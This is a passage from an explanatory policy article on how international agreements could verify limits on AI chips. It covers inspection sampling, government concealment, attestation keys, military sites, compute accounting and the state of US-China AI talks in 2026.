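The limit would also have to fall over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability shrinks threefold each year. To stay equally strict, a limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year and below two after two years. To slow this improvement, they would also restrict some AI research. This part of the draft is much more intrusive than a chip registry, and they describe it as regrettable but necessary.

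### One year of inspections

Suppose two rival governments each agree to own no more than 2 million AI chips and to let the other's inspectors check. The details below are invented, but the steps follow the treaties and proposals above.

1. The host government declares 1.9 million chips at 300 facilities. It either lists every identifier or publishes a cryptographic commitment to the list.
2. Over the next six months, inspectors visit all 300 facilities to make a baseline count. They count the racks and test a random sample of chips.
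3. The host reports later moves. When 2,048 chips go from one facility to another, both facilities confirm it within five days.
4. A public random number selects 600 chips at 30 facilities. Larger facilities have a proportionally greater chance of selection.
5. The inspectors arrive in the country, name a facility and order a freeze on moving hardware. At the racks, they look for the selected chips and attest them with the network disconnected.
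6. By the end of the 30 visits, the inspectors have not found 16 of the 600 chips.
7. The host has two weeks to explain. It says that 12 are at a repair centre and that it scrapped the other four. The inspectors find the 12 but no evidence that anyone scrapped the four.
8. The inspectors refer the four missing chips to a joint commission of the two governments.

If four of 600 randomly chosen chips are missing, the best estimate is that about 13,000 are missing nationwide. The host would probably call the matter trivial, since nobody could train an advanced model on four chips, but 13,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could perform 10^24 operations in just over two days. The true number missing could plausibly be anywhere from about 3,500 to 32,000, and the range would be wider if the missing chips came from only a few facilities.

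BIS can refuse to license more chips for a company that cannot explain a gap, but a commission in which each government has a veto may do nothing. The sanctions in Scher and colleagues' draft are also too severe for a first discrepancy, and a threat to disrupt a country's data centres over four GPUs would not be believable. The agreement should therefore specify smaller, automatic consequences. Unexplained gaps could trigger a full count at the facilities involved and a larger sample elsewhere, and the host could be required to subtract the estimated number of missing chips from its limit until it accounts for them. This would also give the host a reason to keep good repair records.

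### When the government is hiding the chips

A government can hide chips more easily than a smuggler can, because it can order customs officers, electricity companies and the police to help. It can falsify import records, supply a building from a military power station and delay an inspector's visa. It can also make twenty companies each contribute a few chips to one secret training run, so that no company seems to be doing anything unusual. To detect this kind of pooling, Shavit proposes sampling chips from all the companies together, as if they had a single owner. That takes far more inspections and is probably practical only for the largest runs.

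*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars on cheating. It aims to make cheating much harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. Because secret data centres are hard to find, it proposes counting chips as they leave the fab and tracking them from there. Building a secret fab would be harder for a government than hiding servers in a warehouse.

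This works only if the host lets inspectors into its fabs, and it doesn't account for chips a government set aside before the agreement. Scher and colleagues expect each side to assume the other is hiding such chips, so they would have intelligence and police services search for them.

People are another possible source of evidence. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, only hundreds to thousands of experts could contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip manufacturing. Other governments could therefore watch for groups of them moving to secret work. In a similar case in 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb.

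The host could also refuse to let inspectors in. Shavit argues that a refusal would itself suggest guilt, as it does in a financial audit, but governments also refuse inspections for other reasons, such as unrelated disputes. When Russia would not resume New START inspections, the United States accused it of breaking the inspection rules, but the refusal did not show whether Russia had exceeded the treaty's weapons limits. A refusal under a chip agreement would leave the other members with the same uncertainty.

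### Whose keys sign the answers

A Chinese inspector in an American data centre would have good reason to doubt Nvidia's attestation, because the American government could order Nvidia to issue genuine certificates for devices that are not GPUs. Ten thousand cheap computers could then answer challenges at the declared facility while the real GPUs ran somewhere else. American inspectors would have the same doubts about certificates Huawei issued for its own chips.

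A registry covering both the United States and China would probably have to handle keys from both countries' chipmakers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it tried to develop its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If this continues, a growing share of China's chips will have identities that no American company can vouch for.

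The simplest solution is to rely less on keys. An inspector who opens a server can see whether it contains GPUs, and cameras can then show whether anyone removes them. This is one reason the MIRI proposals begin with physical access. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also expresses doubt that existing chips could keep their private keys from the most capable governments.

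Shavit recommends building the security component of each chip from an open-source design, so that both governments can look for back doors. Google's OpenTitan project has produced one such design, and Nvidia, AMD, Google and Microsoft have agreed to use another, Caliptra. Someone would also have to examine finished chips, because publishing a design does not prove that the fab followed it.

Another option is to seal each AI chip in an enclosure with a "guarantee processor", the design Ansari discusses. The processor could be much simpler than the AI chip, which would make it easier for both governments to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that the device would take one to two years to develop and about another year to manufacture and install. It could go on existing chips, but inspectors would have to find them first.

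Each side might still suspect the other of tampering with the processors. The governments could make more processors than they need and let each side take apart a random sample. If 1% had a back door, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one, though the examiners would also have to recognise it. Alternatively, each enclosure could contain two processors, one from each government, and the registry could accept an answer only if both processors had signed it.

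### Military sites

Armed forces also use AI chips, and few would welcome foreign inspectors in a data centre that analyses satellite images. Managed access, which lets the host cover sensitive equipment during an inspection, works fairly well in chemical factories because a large reaction vessel is hard to disguise even when covered. But a covered rack could contain 72 undeclared GPUs, so inspectors would at least need to count the racks and look inside a few of their own choosing.

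Shavit's option of sending selected chips to a neutral site would keep inspectors off the base, but a base with undeclared chips could still pass every inspection. Cameras and guards at the gate would reveal later deliveries if inspectors had first made a reliable count inside.

If a host would not accept even that, the agreement could assume that the base holds as many chips as its power supply can run. A 28-megawatt supply, for example, could run about 20,000 H100s, so the other side would count 20,000 chips against the host's limit, whatever the base actually held. The host could keep the base's contents secret, but it would be allowed fewer chips elsewhere. This would be safe for the other side only if it could measure the power supply from outside, including any generators, and the estimate would become less accurate as chips grew more efficient.

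### Millions of chips and hundreds of missiles

No inspectorate could look at every chip each year, because a chip agreement would cover millions of devices, and technicians replace some of them every day. New START's inspectors dealt with a few hundred missiles on each side. Missiles are also large, expensive, and rarely moved.

The designers mainly reply that inspectors visit buildings, which are far fewer than chips. A country with 10 million chips, at an average of 50,000 per site, would have 200 sites. If each visit took two weeks and inspectors worked 46 weeks a year, 160 inspectors in twenty teams of eight could visit each site about twice a year. They would scan racks, use software to list the chips, and open only a sample of servers.

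Small sites would make this calculation wrong. If just 2% of the 10 million chips were in clusters of 100, they would add 2,000 sites, ten times as many as the large ones. Scher and colleagues' rule would push the owners of such clusters to move their chips into monitored buildings. This would help inspectors a great deal, but universities and small companies could no longer keep their own machines. They could still use the chips over the internet, as cloud customers do now.

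### What the chips are computing

Even a perfect registry would not show whether a declared chip was being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. Inspectors would need this information to enforce a limit on training, though they might not need it to enforce a limit on the number of chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes "compute accounting", in which an operator records what its chips did and proves that too little time is left over for a violation. In one year, 10,000 H100s provide 87.6 million chip-hours. If the operator accounted for 95% of them, the remaining 5% would still be enough for six runs of 10^24 operations at 40% of peak speed. The operator would have to account for more than 99% to rule out even one. A limit of 10^26 operations would be much easier to verify, because one run of that size would use most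 of the year's chip-hours.

To check the operator's records, Shavit would have chips pause at random times, about once every ten days, and save in their memory a hash of the part of the model they were working on. The operator would keep a full account of the training, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors could then repeat selected stretches of the training on computers that both sides trusted and check whether the results matched the hashes. They would not need to see the model or the data themselves.

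Nobody has shown that this would work against a determined cheat. Researchers have found ways to fool earlier versions of the method, and repeated training runs differ slightly because of hardware noise, so inspectors cannot demand an exact match. Shavit describes building a reliable version as an open problem. The two governments would also have to agree on computers that neither could use to steal the other's models.

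Limiting the connections between chips would be less intrusive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. A group could still send text answers to customers but could not efficiently share a large training run with the others. Inspectors could check the cables and watch them with cameras, without seeing any code. But such slow connections might also prevent legitimate work with images and video.

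Measuring power use would be cheaper still, and could reveal training because training a model and using it to answer questions draw electricity in different patterns. But an operator could probably disguise training by running it somewhat more slowly, so inspectors would also need at least temporary access to the code.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) lists six largely independent approaches and proposes using several together, so that a failure in one doesn't ruin the whole system. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and the other three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Some of this technology does not exist yet.

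Most of these checks require inspectors to know where the chips are, because special equipment on declared chips would not reveal a training run on undeclared ones. Providing those locations is the registry's main contribution to an agreement on training.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

No government is publicly known to have adopted or formally proposed a protocol for inspecting AI chips in another country. The most relevant official talks are between the United States and China. In September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. According to the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and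 benefits, and the governments also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

Bessent expected the talks to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. A chip registry would do little to help verify that promise, because a list of chips does not show who approved a military operation.

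Published accounts of the US-China talks do not mention a registry or data centre inspections, though officials could have discussed either in private. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that experts expected the two countries to agree on incident notifications at most, not comprehensive AI rules. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

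The two presidents' public statements in Shenzhen also differed sharply. Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI. Xi's position sounds more favourable to inspections, but opening a data centre to American officials would be much harder than calling for coordination.

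China would also be unlikely to join a registry that BIS used to enforce export controls against it. Global Times reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the November rule on remote access. Shavit suggested in 2023 that verification could benefit China, because the United States might relax its restrictions if it could confirm how Chinese companies used the chips. That offer would have been more attractive then. If Bessent is right that China is ordering few H200s even when it can get licences, access to American chips may no longer persuade it to join unless the offer includes chips better than the H200.

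Some preparation would not require a treaty. Shavit recommends that companies practise inspections in their own data centres, which would produce better estimates of cost and time than the current guesses. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding stricter rules in stages.

Each government would also need a national registry before it could declare its chips to the other. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, made a similar point to VOA about the incident channel, saying that both countries would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. The Chip Security Act would not give the United States a national chip registry, because Huizenga's June amendment exempts chips inside the country.
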